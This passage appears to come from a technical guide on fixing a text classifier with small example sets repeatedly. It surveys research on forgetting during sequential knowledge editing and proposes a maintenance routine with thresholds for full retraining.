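Accuracy usually drops most on the oldest fixes. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the language model that learned 1,000 facts one at a time retained 96% of the last 200 but only 51% of the first 200. *MEMOIR* (2025) describes an editor that reduces this effect by spreading edits over different parameters. After 1,000 edits, it was about 90% accurate on the first 100, compared with 71% for the next-best method, AlphaEdit. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned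 models also did much better on recent edits than on early ones.

After later corrections, some earlier fixes work only for the original wording. *ForgetBench* (2026) reports that one family of editors preserved past answers to the original question, but much less reliably when the question was rephrased. A test that reuses only the ten debugging examples would miss this problem.

A successful fix doesn't show that the model is in good condition. In *Learn Continually, Generalize Rapidly*, Jin, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained models on long sequences of language tasks, many of them classification. Forgetting hurt performance on tasks the models had already learned more than it hurt their ability to learn new ones from a few examples. A classifier that has been corrected many times may therefore accept its thirtieth fix as easily as its first while the earlier fixes weaken.

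### Why training on all the fixes together is safer

Some recent work on editing facts helps explain the difference between correcting errors one after another and correcting them together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to language models both ways. Their editors calculate a weight change directly instead of taking gradient steps. They treat a weight matrix $W_0$ as a table that turns a vector $k$, representing the subject of a fact, into a vector $v$ that leads to the desired answer, and look for the change $\Delta$ that minimizes

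$$\lambda_1\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K - V\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert^2$$

The matrices $K$ and $V$ hold the vectors for the edits, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold those for knowledge the model should keep. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between making the edits and keeping that knowledge.

An editor that solves this for all the edits at once finds the best compromise among them. One that makes each edit without regard to the earlier ones keeps adding changes on top of each other. Liu and colleagues proved upper limits on how much the weights can grow after $t$ edits. The limit is proportional to $t$ if the editor ignores earlier edits, proportional to $1+\log t$ if it tries to preserve them, and constant if it matches the solution for all the edits at once. Going from 1,000 edits to 10,000 raises the limit tenfold in the first case, by about 30% in the second and not at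 all in the third.

These are worst cases, but the experimental results followed the same order. After about 2,000 edits, made one fact at a time with two standard methods, a Llama 3 model became sharply worse at both sentiment classification and the edited facts. Liu and colleagues then derived an update that takes one edit at a time and still reaches the joint solution. A Qwen3 model edited this way scored 83.0% on sentiment after 1,000 edits and 81.5% after 10,000. The update is exact only if the team keeps the original weights and calculates every edit's target from them.

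The number of edits a model can take depends heavily on the method. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME, an editor designed for single facts, had lost every earlier edit by the 25th, while MEMIT, designed for many at once, lost none in the same kind of test. *BetaEdit* (2026) includes several editors that succeeded on most of 300 edits but on none of 5,000. A method that works well for a few dozen fixes may therefore still fail after a few hundred. All these edits changed single facts in much larger models, so the thresholds don't apply to a BERT classifier that learns a phenomenon from ten examples.

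### A maintenance routine

Nobody has tested a long series of ten-example fixes on one classifier, so the following routine is inferred from the studies above. Its numerical limits are starting points that a team should adjust.

1. **Record the version with every error report.** Before choosing debugging examples, rerun all open reports on the current model. Some of the errors will have disappeared, and there is no reason to train on those.
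2. **Keep every past set.** For each phenomenon, store the debugging examples, the held-out examples and the near misses, and add some rewordings to the held-out set. If the labelling rules change, relabel the old sets too, or the tests will enforce the old rules.
3. **Start each fix from the last fully trained model**, not from the latest corrected one. Train on the debugging examples of all the phenomena so far, together with original examples that a trial fix breaks.
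4. **Run all the old tests before release.** Compare the result with the last fully trained model as well as with the version now in use.
5. **Retrain fully when the fixes pass a limit** that the team set in advance.

When a fix takes seconds, starting again from the same model each time adds little delay, and it prevents the slow drift seen in Lin and colleagues' stream. The team can also withdraw a fix by leaving its examples out of the next run. After 20 fixes, there would be 200 debugging examples. Under Malon and colleagues' rule, the search would then have to find 400 in-danger examples, which takes about 16,000 tries if the trial fix breaks 2.5% of the original data. At the speed they measured, this would still take only about a minute of computing.

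Intensive fine-tuning is untested on 200 examples of 20 different phenomena. Training has to continue until every example is classified correctly, which will take more steps and may do more damage. If original accuracy suffers, the team can continue from the current model instead and replay original data along with a few debugging examples from each earlier phenomenon, but it should never replay the held-out examples.

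The limits might look like this:

| What the team monitors | Compared with | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Last fully trained model | 0.5 points lower | Retrain fully |
| All earlier phenomena, pooled | Their scores when first fixed | 5 points lower | Retrain fully |
| One earlier phenomenon | Its score when first fixed | Significant drop | Redo the fix with more of its examples |
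| Fixes since the last full training | – | 20 | Retrain fully |

If each fix lowers the original accuracy by 0.1 points, five fixes reach the total loss allowed, although none of them would have looked harmful by itself. The earlier calculations would give different figures for a rarer phenomenon or more expensive retraining. The cap of 20 is a cautious guess, included mainly because the other three limits depend on tests that may miss something.

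As the tests accumulate, false alarms become common. If 20 phenomena are tested separately, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Pooling 40 held-out examples from each phenomenon gives a test of 800 examples, which is much more reliable than any of the separate tests. If performance drops on a single phenomenon, the team should collect fresh examples of it before changing the model. Fresh examples are useful even without a drop, because a team that checks the same held-out set before every release will gradually favour fixes that happen to do well on it.

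When a limit is passed, the full retraining should include all the accumulated debugging examples and give them extra weight. The old tests remain in use because retraining can bring back errors that users saw disappear months before.
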